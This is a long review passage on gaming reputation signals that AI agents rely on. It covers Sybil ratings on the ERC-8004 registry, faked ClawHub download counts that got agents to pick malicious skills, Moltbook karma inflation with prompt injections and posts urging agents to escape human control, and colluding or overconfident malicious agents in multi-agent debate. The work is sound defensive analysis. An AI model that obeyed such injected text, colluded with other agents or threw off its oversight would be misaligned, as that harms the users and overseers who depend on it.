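A new wallet can do nothing until it holds some of the chain's currency to pay fees. Xiong and colleagues identified the account that first sent currency to each reviewer, grouped reviewers whose funding led back to the same source, and linked groups across chains. They call these groups candidate coordinated campaigns when explaining the method, but in their headline results they say the members showed "coordinated Sybil behavior".

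Wallets belonging to unrelated people can have the same first funder. Many people buy currency on an exchange and withdraw it to a new wallet, and an exchange typically pays out withdrawals from a small number of its own accounts. Xiong and colleagues exclude funders that are smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but exchanges often use ordinary accounts for withdrawals. The paper, including its appendices, describes no step that removes known exchange wallets and gives no false-positive rate.

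Platforms that set up wallets for their users could cause the same error. In the study's analysis of registrations, an account associated with a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 new agent identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them to separate addresses. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a platform can register many agents without operating them all. A platform could similarly pay the first fees for many independent reviewers, but the study does not test for this.

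The appendices contain strong evidence of coordination among some groups of wallets. On BSC, 20 wallets with the same funder filed 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, including 6,295 within 24 hours. These ratings made up about 74% of all the feedback on the chain. Twenty unrelated customers of an exchange would be very unlikely to behave this way. On Ethereum, nine wallets with a common funder gave three agents a total of 90 ratings, and 89% of those ratings were scores of 100.

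The clearest case on Base involves 80 wallets that one operator funded through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them made no transactions afterward. The main Sybil count excludes these wallets because their money came from a smart contract. The method can therefore miss coordinated reviewers as well as flag innocent ones. An attacker who knows about it can also evade it by funding each wallet from a different source.

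Reviewers who are clearly coordinated may still not be trying to deceive anyone. In the large BSC group, 73% of the ratings were 70, a score that someone selling praise would be unlikely to give. Xiong and colleagues removed the flagged ratings and recalculated the scores of agents that also had feedback from other reviewers. The median score fell by 11 points on Ethereum, rose by 9 on BSC, and barely changed on Base.

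The pattern on Ethereum looks most like promotion. There, 81% of the rated agents a buyer could use, meaning those with a valid registration file and a listed service, had flagged feedback. Among those that also had other ratings, removing the flagged feedback lowered the median score by about 16 points. On Base, flagged feedback was widespread, even on agents that offered nothing to review. About 41% of rated agents on Base had no link to a registration file.

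Xiong and colleagues interpret the repetitive patterns as automated attempts to seed reputations. Some of the feedback could instead come from services that rate thousands of agents automatically. De Rossi and colleagues' autumn draft anticipated automated "watch tower" reviewers, and a company that ran one from several wallets would probably have funded them all from the same account. Its ratings might be accurate, but they should count as one opinion. Xiong and colleagues remove such ratings entirely, which is why so many agents end up with no feedback. If each group of wallets with the same funder had one vote, those agents would keep a score, though often from a single source.

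Ratings that cite a payment show how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. Base had 770 of them, and the method flagged 713, or 92.6%, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that citing a payment does not indicate whether a rating is genuine, because nobody verifies the claim. However, 669 of the 770 cite an identifier that matches a real payment, nearly always through the escrow of one marketplace, the Agent Commerce Protocol, so at least 612 of the flagged ratings cite real payments. The published figures do not show whether the reviewers copied the identifiers from the public ledger, paid themselves, or are genuine customers whose wallets have a common funder.

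### Measurements since May 2026

The registry has kept growing. In *Most ERC-8004 reputation is manufactured*, TrustAgent, a company that sells risk scores for agents, counted 374,082 feedback records on Base as of 28 July 2026. One agent had received 75.1% of them from 62 addresses, an average of about 4,530 ratings per address. Of the 11,040 reviewers on the chain, 89.6% had rated only one agent.

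TrustAgent also groups reviewers by first funder, but in a sample of 150 agents with 498 feedback records, it flagged only 8.8% of the records, compared with Xiong and colleagues' 92.6%. TrustAgent attributes the gap to sampling. A few agents with very many ratings dominate any count of records, while a sample of agents mostly reflects those with one or two reviews.

That explanation is incomplete, because Xiong and colleagues also counted by agent and found flagged feedback on 96.2% of rated agents on Base. The agent that dominated the July count could not have distorted theirs, since no agent in their data had more than 1,552 ratings. Either the two filters work differently or the reviewers changed a great deal in eleven weeks. Neither source gives an error rate, so it is unclear which filter is more accurate.

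The basic counts also conflict. TrustAgent found 27,615 rated agents on Base, about 1,000 fewer than Xiong and colleagues had found in May. Excluding the dominant agent, it counted about 93,000 ratings, while the May data imply at least 121,000. Nobody can delete a rating from the blockchain, so at least one dataset must be wrong or incomplete.

Simpler statistics do not require knowing who funded whom. By October 2026, ASPERN, a company that sells data on agents and the money they manage, had counted 735,701 ratings. Ten addresses had written 42% of them. Of the 93,000 rated agents, 75,042 (81%) had exactly one rater, so each of their scores reflects a single opinion, whether or not the rater was honest. ASPERN does not say which chains these totals cover.

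Most registered agents have no ratings. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David examined about 34,000 agents on Ethereum up to 9 June 2026 and found that 95% had never had a reviewer and only 35 had more than four. Agents rarely rated one another. A reader objected that most dealings between agents happen off the blockchain, so there may be more trust than the ratings show. OB-David agreed that this was a serious limitation, especially on Ethereum, where high fees discourage feedback. The objection matters for studying how agents cooperate, but it does not help a relying party, who can use only the ratings that reviewers have filed.

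Studies of the wider ecosystem describe a similar gap between registration and use. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin and Chen, 2026) analysed 386,665 registered identities. ASPERN had counted 941,317 by October, although the two may cover different chains, and only 22% of those in ASPERN's count had a readable file. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, who found many registrations but little activity, and found that the better evidence was concentrated in a small group of agents. A buyer might still learn something useful about an agent in that group by reading its individual records instead of its average rating.

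Reviewers seldom seem to revoke their ratings. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) contains no revocations. A mistaken or malicious rating is therefore likely to keep counting toward an agent's score unless whoever calculates the score excludes it.

The standard was still a draft in May 2026, according to Quicknode, although its contracts were already running on several chains. *SoK* (2026), an October review of economic infrastructure for agents, notes that reviewers still do not have to link their feedback to completed work.

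A proposed extension, ERC-8294, would strengthen validation by letting a network of validators check an agent's work in place of a single address. 林 (2026) reports in *Pocket Network Foundation 聯手推 ERC-8294，強化以太坊去中心化 AI 代理驗證* that the Pocket Network Foundation and its partners submitted it in June 2026. A caller could specify how many separate operators must take part, which addresses the problem of one party posing as many, provided the network can tell operators apart. But the proposal covers only the validation registry. The rules for filing ratings would not change, so an owner could still praise its own agent from a new wallet.

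## How have popularity counts been exploited on agent skill stores and social networks?

Users usually see a download count or vote total as a single number that doesn't show who produced it, whereas anyone can look up which account filed a rating on ERC-8004. In early 2026, security researchers inflated such numbers on two new platforms for AI agents, the skill store ClawHub and the social network Moltbook. Real attackers were also active on both platforms, although those on ClawHub seem to have relied mainly on other methods.

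### How ClawHub ranked its skills

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own computers and control through messaging apps. It can read files, send email and run programs. The developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot and has since renamed it twice. ClawHub, originally ClawdHub, is OpenClaw's public store, where anyone can publish a skill. An installed skill has broad access to the computer, because the agent carries out the skill's instructions.

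*Hijacking trust*, a report from Silverfort, which sells identity security, explains how the store ranked skills in March 2026. Skills with more downloads appeared higher in search results, and people browsing the store saw the download count beside each name. An agent searching for a skill chose from a list of names, short descriptions and scores, which depended on each skill's download count and how well its text matched the request. A false count could therefore mislead a person directly and an agent through the score.

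### Two experiments with false downloads

Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, tested this weakness first. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, dates the experiment to 26 January 2026. O'Reilly published a skill called "What Would Elon Do?", which promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk. In an interview with the technology news site The Stack, O'Reilly described pushing the skill's download count above 4,000 by sending the same request repeatedly. The store did not limit the requests or check whether they all came from one person.

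The skill reached the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries downloaded it before O'Reilly stopped the experiment. MITRE's summary reports over 4,000 downloads in an hour, but these were the false downloads, not victims.

The skill was harmless. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reports that it displayed a message telling users they had just been harmlessly hacked. The skill's page, *What Would Elon Do?* by orlyjamie, explains that the original also sent an anonymous signal so that O'Reilly could count how often it ran. In February, another skill directory, ClawKit, listed a version without that signal. The listing had an "Official Verified" label and 1,287 stars, above a warning from O'Reilly that stars can be faked.

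Cisco, which sells security products, published a widely read warning about the same skill. Chang, Narajala and Habler ran "What Would Elon Do?" through Cisco's new skill scanner and reported nine problems, two of them critical. They called the skill "functionally malware" and noted that someone had inflated its ranking to first place. 404 Media identifies the skill as O'Reilly's, but the warning does not mention O'Reilly, which makes the case look like a separate criminal attack. The skill did contain a hidden instruction to contact an outside server, as the scan found, but O'Reilly says the server collected no user data.

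By March the store's normal download route had the checks that O'Reilly had found missing. It limited the rate of requests and counted each user or internet address at most once an hour per skill. Silverfort's researchers found another route to the counter that bypassed every check. The developers had apparently meant only the store's own software to use this route, but had left it open to everyone.

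Silverfort researchers published a skill that claimed to manage Outlook email and calendars, then made more than 20,000 fake download requests for it. Within minutes it ranked first in its category. Over six days it ran about 3,900 times, in more than 50 cities and at several public companies, and each run sent Silverfort the user's name and the computer's network name. When the researchers asked their own OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks, it chose theirs, citing its high score. Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March, and the store's developers fixed it within 24 hours.

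The 3,900 runs may include many by the same person. Silverfort did not publish an identical skill with an honest count, so it is unclear how many of the runs the false downloads caused. The test with the agent was a single request. Still, the skill started with no downloads in a store with thousands of skills, and few people would have scrolled far enough to find it without the false downloads.

The fix removed the shortcut, but an hourly limit only slows an attacker down. One IP address can still add 24 downloads a day to a skill, so an attacker with 200 addresses could add 4,800 a day. That is more than O'Reilly needed to reach first place, though another check might catch the pattern.

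### Malware that did not need a false count

O'Reilly and Silverfort were demonstrating what an attacker could do, but criminals were already using the store. Koi, another security company, audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub in early February and judged 341 of them malicious. It attributed 335 of those to the largest known campaign, which it named ClawHavoc and which worked by imitation.

A typical ClawHavoc skill had professional-looking documentation and a plausible purpose, such as summarising YouTube videos. It supposedly required users to first install another program, which stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Koi counted 111 skills posing as cryptocurrency tools and 29 with names similar to ClawHub's, meant to catch people who mistyped it. The attackers published many skills under familiar names and waited for people to find them. Koi does not report that they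 inflated any download counts.

A malicious skill can also have a high count because it has fooled many people. *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*, from the security software vendor Snyk, describes a skill named "clawhub" that had 7,743 downloads, with no sign that anyone had faked them. After the store removed it, the skill came back under a slightly different name, a simple case of whitewashing.

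Estimates of the share of malicious skills vary widely. By 16 February Koi had raised its count on ClawHub to 824, but the store had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the share had fallen from 12% to under 8%. An academic audit, *ClawdPwned*, found 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556, or 2%. The store may already have removed many of the skills that Koi reported, or the audit may have used a stricter standard. One of the 49 offered to manipulate votes from several accounts while avoiding detection, so ClawHub users could get a tool for faking popularity on other sites.

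### What scanning catches

The store responded to the February reports by scanning skills for malware with VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs, and ClawScan, which analyses a skill's code. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reviewed the store between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills, all real attacks, still available for download. Palo Alto Networks lists Koi's product among the protections it recommends, so its findings and Koi's are not commercially independent.

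Two of the five skills posed as assistants for TradingView, a site for financial traders, and installed password-stealing software on Macs. They used ClawHavoc's false prerequisite in nearly the same form as more than 300 earlier skills, yet one received a "Pass" and the other received no verdict. A third skill followed its malicious command with 22 megabytes of filler, which made the file too large for many scanners to process. Another security firm, JFrog, had publicly identified this skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

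The remaining two skills contained no conventional malware. One presented itself as a financial adviser and made the agent recommend products through links that earned the publisher a commission. The other directed agents to pool cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet before a new token launched. The publisher bought first, at the lowest price, and could then sell to outside buyers who mistook the agents' coordinated purchases for public demand. A scanner that checks for password theft or hidden programs would be unlikely to flag either skill.

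ClawHub removed all five after Unit 42 reported them, and in June it added a scanner from NVIDIA. The scanners' failure rate can't be calculated from the five missed skills, because Unit 42 does not report how many malicious skills the scanners stopped. Silverfort's test skill also escaped detection in March. Silverfort's researchers had hidden the data collection in a function that looked like ordinary usage reporting.

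In a June 2026 test, a skill with a clean scan appeared popular because it was in a collection with many stars. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AIR, a security firm preparing to launch its own skill marketplace, wrote a skill that claimed to build web pages with a Google design tool. AIR submitted it to a GitHub collection of 156 skills that had about 36,000 stars, rather than to ClawHub. The maintainers accepted it after a few days. Anyone who checked the stars would then see the collection's total, most of which users had presumably given before the skill was added.

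Every scanner that AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, rated the skill safe. The scanners examined only the files in the package, which sent the agent to an outside web page for setup instructions. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced that page with a harmful version, but its script collected only an email address.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, but nobody else has confirmed that figure. AIR had also advertised the skill on Instagram, so the stars may have contributed little to that total. There is better evidence that the scanners are weak. Three weeks earlier, another security firm, Trail of Bits, had evaded ClawHub's own detector, Cisco's scanner and three others. It pointed out that an attacker can keep changing a skill until a scanner passes it.

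Scanning would not prevent inflated download counts, even if it caught all malware. A skill with safe code can still rank highly because of fake downloads, which pushes competitors with real download counts down the list.

### Accounts and karma on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and is modelled on Reddit. Votes from other agents add up to a score called karma, and a "Hot" feed is meant to show recent posts with many votes. OpenClaw agents that join receive instructions to check the site about every 30 minutes, so whoever controls the top of the feed can repeatedly show them text.

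The site was meant to have one agent per person, but it had no effective way to enforce this. *What Is Moltbook?* cites research by the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. The site didn't limit how fast one person could register more. Some posters were also people rather than agents. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) notes that people could get past the site's test for agents and post through the agents' accounts.

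Some vote totals are hard to explain as honest voting. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covers nine days of activity by 27,269 agents. The highest-scoring post had 730,718 votes, about 27 times the number of agents in the study. Registered accounts that never posted may have cast some of the extra votes.

One account could also vote more than once. An agent called CircuitDreamer publicly described a flaw in the voting system, with working code to exploit it. If many votes from one account arrived together, the system could accept several of them before recording the first. Zhang and colleagues do not establish that anyone used this flaw on the top posts. They interpret the huge scores as the result of agents reacting to certain triggers, but repeated votes from a few accounts seem at least as likely an explanation.

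A few faked scores, rather than what agents like to read, may explain much of the gap in one of the study's main findings, that posts containing attacks scored six times as high as other posts, an average of 309 compared with 51. The four top posts, which encouraged agents to break free of human control or their safety rules, had about 2.8 million votes between them. The study found 15,915 attacks in posts and comments combined. If its average for attack posts includes those four, they contribute more than half of it, and the others average at most about 136, which is still well above 51.

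The comment counts were unreliable even without an attacker. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* found posts with 43,000 to 113,000 comments. Some of these posts had led the "Hot" feed for over 17 days. Agents fetched the same posts at each visit and commented again, but if an agent voted again, the second vote cancelled the first. Zenity Labs belongs to Zenity, which sells security for AI agents.

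Real users of the site also tried to exploit karma. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes a post that claimed from the start to be popular already, and drew enough votes to make the claim true. Some agents recognised the trick and explained it in the comments. Tran's *Lessons from Moltbook* reports 506 attempted prompt injections in the first 72 hours, some of which could make an agent upvote a post or follow an account. Votes gained this way come from genuine, independent accounts, so limiting registrations would not prevent the attack.

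### Taking over an established account

Wiz also found a flaw that made reputation theft possible. Moltbook's developers had left a key to the site's database in code that any visitor could read, according to *Agents run amok* by Okta, which sells identity products. Fortune (2026) reported that anyone on the internet could read and change the database, which held the access keys of 1.5 million agents. Someone with an agent's key could impersonate that agent, according to Tenable, a security company.

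An attacker could have looked up the agents with the most karma and posted as them without other agents being able to tell. Wiz's researchers also confirmed that they could alter existing posts, so an attacker could have replaced a popular post's text with instructions for the agents reading it while keeping its votes. The researchers demonstrated only the access that these attacks would need. Moltbook went offline for 44 hours and reset the agents' keys, which would have made any stolen keys useless.

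### Zenity's campaign

In February Zenity Labs tested how many agents it could persuade to visit a website it controlled, using only Moltbook's ordinary features. Burt (2026) reported the results on 18 February in *Moltbook is Dangerous, but Scale Doesn’t Match the Hype*. The researchers first tried different posts on their own agents, which ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The agents mostly ignored crude prompt injections and skipped or downvoted attention-seeking posts. They responded better to stories, open questions and discussion of how agents work.

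Moltbook limited how often an account could post and suspended accounts that posted repetitive text. The researchers got around these rules by opening more accounts and varying the text. They also had their accounts upvote one another's posts. One post received 35 upvotes, 14 of them from the researchers' own accounts, and 19 comments from other accounts.

In less than a week, the website recorded more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries. A Zenity product page gives lower figures, over 900 addresses and 1,400 visits, perhaps from an earlier count. Several agents can share an address and a single agent can change its address, so the number of addresses may not match the number of agents. Each visit shows only that an agent followed a link. Zenity Labs did not test whether the same agents would have installed a program or sent money.

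The campaign is better evidence of the influence of many accounts than of votes. Zenity Labs estimated that a new post needed about 1,100 upvotes in under a minute to reach the ten hottest posts, so it relied on the feed of newest posts, where votes do not affect the order. The 14 planted votes may have made the example post look more credible to agents there, but Zenity Labs did not test a version without them.

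### What the posts contained, and what followed

10a Labs, which sells threat intelligence, used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the site's first 17 days. The model labelled 18.28% of them as harmful. About 12.9% of all posts were manipulative, which included flattery, scare stories and demands for obedience, and 3.7% were insulting or hateful. Another 1.48%, or 3,378 posts, were explicitly malicious, such as attempts to steal passwords or get agents to install untrusted skills. A security specialist checked the malicious posts by hand. Human reviewers disagreed with the model most often about manipulative posts, so that figure is the least certain.

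A few operators could dominate the site. 10a Labs found two spam campaigns, with a peak of about 5,000 posts in one minute. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination among 13.7% of agents, such as numbered names, identical text or matching hours of activity. In one operation, 136 agents posted the same cryptocurrency message a total of 2,411 times. These agents almost certainly had a common owner, though similar names alone can have innocent explanations.

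10a Labs found that karma was the second most common topic among agents' posts with more than 50 comments, and that much of the discussion was criticism of the scoring system and leaderboard. Some posters were openly hostile from the start. *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, identifies two prolific manipulators, "AdolfHitler" and "TheHackerMan". Researcher Michael Riegler says people had instructed them to behave this way.

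Over the following weeks, Simula's researchers saw spam and cryptocurrency promotion replace manipulation. By the time of Zenity's campaign, spam appeared in the main forum every few seconds, and an ordinary post could drop out of the 15 newest in less than a minute. 10a Labs cites a study by Chen and colleagues that found explosive growth followed by spam and falling engagement. Moltbook still had more than 1.5 million registered agents on 27 February, but that total is also a popularity count, and anyone with a script had been able to add to it.

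## Why do AI agents trust ratings and other agents, and how is that exploited?

Star ratings, badges, customer reviews and other agents' claims all reach an AI agent in the same context, the text and images that the model reads before it acts. A rating calculated from thousands of purchases looks the same there as one that somebody made up. Some agents could investigate, for example by looking up a seller on another site, if their operators gave them the tools and a reason to spend the time. Others choose using only the information already in their context.

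Ratings carry real information, and an agent that ignored them would often buy worse products. The danger of relying on them depends on how much a rating influences the agent's choice and whether the agent discounts claims that anyone could have written.

### How far a rating moves a purchase

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) measured the first of these with a mock online shop. An agent saw a screenshot of eight products and had to pick one that would suit a typical person. The listings came from Amazon and covered eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page, shuffling the products and randomly changing prices, ratings, review counts and tags. Because the changes were random, product quality cannot explain their effect on the agent's choices. The agents acted on the altered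 ratings even though these reflected no real customer's opinion.

The researchers fitted a standard model of choice in which each product j has an attractiveness U and the agent picks it with probability:

exp(Uⱼ) / [exp(U₁) + … + exp(U₈)]

Each feature adds a fixed amount to U, which multiplies the product's odds by a fixed factor. For GPT-4.1, an extra tenth of a star added 0.83 to U, which multiplied the odds by exp(0.83), or about 2.3. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, so the extra tenth raises them to 2.3 to 9, a chance of about 20%. The table shows how several changes affect a product that starts at 10%. The row for reviews applies the same formula to the published estimates.

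| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

With GPT-4.1 as the buyer, a rating a tenth of a star higher would let a seller charge 67% more without losing sales, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the badge would let the seller charge 138% more. Gaining that tenth of a star may not take many fake ratings. By the formula for capped ratings given earlier, a product with 200 ratings averaging 4.4 out of 5 needs 40 false five-star ratings to reach 4.5, and those also increase its review count.

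The agents did not weigh ratings consistently. In a separate test, Allouah and colleagues showed them products that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher than the rest. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%. Position on the page also strongly affected the agents' choices, and telling them to ignore it barely helped. The badge and position effects persisted when the agents received a plain data list instead of a screenshot, so misread images can't explain them.

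The endorsement badge lost much of its influence when the agents were instructed to prioritise price. An operator who knows what matters for a purchase can therefore make an agent rely less on other people's opinions, at least when the agent can read the price directly. This is harder for qualities that a listing cannot show, such as durability.

The experiment did not compare the agents with human shoppers, who also respond to ratings and badges. The agents could not open product pages or read individual reviews, which might have exposed a fake. The three models date from 2025.

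### Claims in the seller's own words

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) gave its agents more room to investigate. In this simulated market, customers' agents looked for restaurants or contractors, messaged the businesses' agents and paid for an order. Each customer wanted particular items and amenities, which the agent could ask about. The researchers then added manipulative text to business descriptions, including claims to credentials such as a Michelin Guide listing, invented reviews, an invented count of 50,000 satisfied customers, warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants, and prompt injections.

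Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of them, in most cases averaging fewer than one payment out of a possible three to the manipulative business. Gemini's average rose to 1.6 when a restaurant used a strong prompt injection posing as an emergency alert about its competitors. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Prompt injection often diverted all their payments, and fake credentials and invented popularity also won extra orders from the small models.

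Gemini 2.5 Flash largely ignored a restaurant's boasts about its popularity, yet the "Overall Pick" badge in the mock shop swayed it more than it swayed any other model. One explanation is that Gemini distinguishes a seller's advertising from a signal that appears to come from the platform. The difference may also come from the tasks, since the mock shop gave agents no specific requirements and no one to question. If the first explanation is right, attackers will gain more from corrupting the platform's own scores with false ratings or faked download counts than from writing flattering descriptions.

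Agents that resist false claims can still be careless buyers. Every model in *Magentic Marketplace* strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60 to 100% of the time. Even Sonnet 4.5, the hardest to manipulate, always took the first offer in some conditions. A business with an excellent record can therefore lose to one that replies faster, because the agent never compares them.

### Tests from late 2026

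Newer models still have this problem. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports that nine models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of 6,156 Christmas-shopping runs. Only Claude Opus never did. If each model made the same number of runs, the other eight averaged about 42%. Because the bait was a deal, the result is better evidence of how readily agents accept an implausible offer than of how much ratings influence them. Opus's result suggests that a model can learn to refuse such offers.

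The choice of model also affects honest purchases. In *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog* (Manic, 2026), three Claude models chose from the same 20 products 1,980 times and never agreed on the top one. A seller who wants to manipulate agents may need different tactics for different models, and a model update can make a tactic ineffective. For example, Allouah and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the bottom row of products in its preview version but the top row in its official release.

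Live chatbots also fail to check who is behind a shop. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a study in which Podqi asked three chatbots questions about roughly 151 brands, such as where to buy their products. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. These sites impersonated real retailers, revived the names of defunct ones or sold knockoffs. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper.

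Most of these shops used a brand's name to borrow its reputation, so they didn't need to fake a rating. Smaller brands were most likely to lose their place to a scam site, perhaps because less information about their real shops is available online. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* reports that scammers are using AI to create such shops, which makes new ones cheaper to produce.

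Landymore also recounts how a BBC journalist made up a claim to be a renowned hot-dog-eating champion and got ChatGPT to repeat it to other users.

### How trust passes from one agent to another

Agents that work together add another source of unchecked text, since one agent's output becomes the next one's input. Suppose a respected research agent asks a little-known agent to summarise web pages, and an attacker has planted a false claim or a prompt injection on one of them. The little-known agent repeats it in its summary, and the research agent includes it in a report. A third agent accepts the report because of the research agent's excellent record, without learning where the planted text came from. The attacker benefits from a genuine reputation without earning or stealing it.

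Ordinary errors spread the same way. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) gives the example of an agent that extracts the wrong user number from a conversation and passes it on. The next agent assumes the number is valid and looks up the wrong person's accounts.

Agents can also confirm one another's claims in a circle. One agent publishes a guess, a second repeats it, and the first later takes the second's statement as independent support. Suppose each agent is right about yes-or-no questions 80% of the time, and a relying party initially considers both answers equally likely. One report makes a claim 80% likely to be true. Three independent reports that agree each multiply the odds by four, giving 64 to 1, or about 98%. If the second and third agents merely copied the first, the claim is still only 80% likely. An attacker who supplies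 a false first report can therefore make it seem well supported if honest agents repeat it.

Some systems similarly give more weight to answers that agents say they are sure of, which malicious agents can exploit. If seven honest agents find a problem hard and each report 40% confidence, their votes add up to 2.8. Three malicious agents that each claim 99% confidence outvote them with a total of 2.97. The malicious agents face no penalty for claiming certainty unless the system records how often each agent's confident answers are wrong and reduces its weight accordingly.

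The evidence for these mechanisms varies. Nguyen and colleagues list 193 threats to multi-agent systems in nine categories, one of which is trust exploitation. They prompted a generative model to look for weaknesses, and an expert in agent systems then reviewed the roughly 1,700 candidates it produced. A listed threat is therefore plausible, but it may not have been carried out.

Other studies have tested parts of this process. Amayuelas and colleagues (2024) found that attackers can make debating agents conform to a wrong majority, and Liu and colleagues (2025) found that manipulating one agent can be enough to mislead a group. Park and colleagues (2026) studied financial discussions in which agents built trust with their peers and then fed them fabricated information. In work by Hu and colleagues (2026), colluding agents made different contributions that supported the same false conclusion,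 which is harder to spot than several agents repeating one sentence.

Tran describes research in which agents that interacted repeatedly settled on shared conventions, which a small committed minority could overturn once it reached a critical size. The new agreement can look like a real consensus, especially to an agent that hears of it through a long chain. Tran also discusses "AI Recommendation Poisoning", an attack that Microsoft researchers have documented. A prompt injection tries to make a user's assistant keep recommending a particular company, so that the company benefits from the user's existing trust in the assistant.

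### Checking the answer as well as the record

In the earlier example about the centre of a circle, weighting votes by past performance let three malicious agents outvote seven honest ones. MiniRep, a defence for multi-agent debate, keeps these weights but adjusts them for the quality of the current answer before counting votes.

To estimate quality, it combines two kinds of evidence. One is how well an answer agrees with the others, counting agents that run on the same model as a single source. The other is the verdict of a small language model that Zhang and colleagues trained to recognise wrong answers. A second program looks for signs of manipulation, such as a false claim that the other agents agree. The main part of the adjustment is:

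new weight = past weight × exp[3(q − m) − 8r]

Here q is the quality of the agent's answer, m is the median quality of all answers, and r is the estimated risk that the agent is malicious. Suppose the three malicious agents each have a past weight of 1 and the seven honest ones 0.3, so the wrong answer leads by 3.0 to 2.1. If the wrong answer has a quality of 0.3 and the right one 0.7, each malicious agent's weight falls to exp(−1.2), or about 0.3. The right answer then wins by 2.1 to 0.9, even if the system detects no risk. When the system flags an answer, r is at least 0.9 and a further penalty divides the agent's weight by 100.

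MiniRep also limits the combined weight of agents built on the same model, so three equal copies together count for 1.11 times as much as one. It then picks seven of the ten agents, holds a weighted vote and updates their records. An agent's recent-quality score falls faster after a poor answer than it rises after a good one, and a flagged agent carries a penalty for at least three more tasks.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system with ten agents, three of them malicious, on 100 tasks each from MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval Pro (programming problems), and GoEmotions (identifying the emotions a text expresses). In three of the seven attacks, the malicious agents coordinated their answers by submitting the same wrong answer, searching for the most damaging one, or reaching the same false conclusion in different ways. Two attacks made a small change to an honest answer, such as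 replacing a plus sign with a minus. In the last two, the malicious agents behaved well for 30 tasks before attacking.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over different mixtures of models. The attacked rows are also averaged over all seven attacks and different choices of malicious agents. A GoEmotions answer counts as correct only if every label is right.

| | Majority vote | Beta | EigenTrust | MiniRep |
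|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH, no attack | 59.25 | 55.25 | 56.00 | 66.75 |
| MATH, attacked | 43.75 | 54.37 | 42.01 | 61.95 |
| HumanEval Pro, no attack | 79.50 | 76.75 | 76.50 | 77.75 |
| HumanEval Pro, attacked | 51.75 | 73.87 | 77.92 | 78.15 |
| GoEmotions, no attack | 18.50 | 21.50 | 17.75 | 21.75 |
| GoEmotions, attacked | 10.71 | 19.59 | 12.42 | 21.16 |

MiniRep had the highest score under attack on all three benchmarks, although Beta beat it on GoEmotions under a measure that gives credit for partly correct labels. On MATH, MiniRep led Beta by 11.5 points with no attackers present and by about 7.6 under attack, so its large lead there does not come from better resistance to attack. MiniRep seems to pick better answers generally, probably with the help of the trained verifier. The other methods received the verifier's assessments only after each vote, to update their records. Zhang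 and colleagues did not run MiniRep without the verifier, so it is unclear how much reputation contributes.

Attackers who first earned a good record gained little against MiniRep. In one programming test, the attackers controlled agents built on the strongest models, answered honestly for 30 tasks and then attacked on the remaining 70. Majority voting failed 38 of those 70 tasks that it got right in a run without attackers, compared with six for Beta and one for MiniRep. Across the eight programming tests of attackers with good records, MiniRep beat the best alternative in five, tied in two and lost in one. The wins were by one to three tasks out of 100, which could be chance.

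Beta's good result is surprising because its score falls slowly after a long run of honest conduct. But attackers who lie 70 times in a row give any record-keeping system plenty of time to detect them. A patient attacker might lie only once, on the most important task, while its record is still perfect. MiniRep would then depend entirely on recognising that one wrong answer. Its detector flagged only about 35% of malicious answers on MATH and 10% on HumanEval Pro, so much of the protection has to come from the milder adjustment for quality.

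The test conditions also favoured the defence. The system knew which agents ran on the same model, and agents could not change identity. It could flag at most three of the ten answers as suspicious, the same as the number of attackers. Zhang and colleagues did not test attackers who knew how the verifier worked and wrote answers to fool it. When all ten agents ran on weaker models, MiniRep scored slightly below Beta on MATH (35.71% versus 36.04%).

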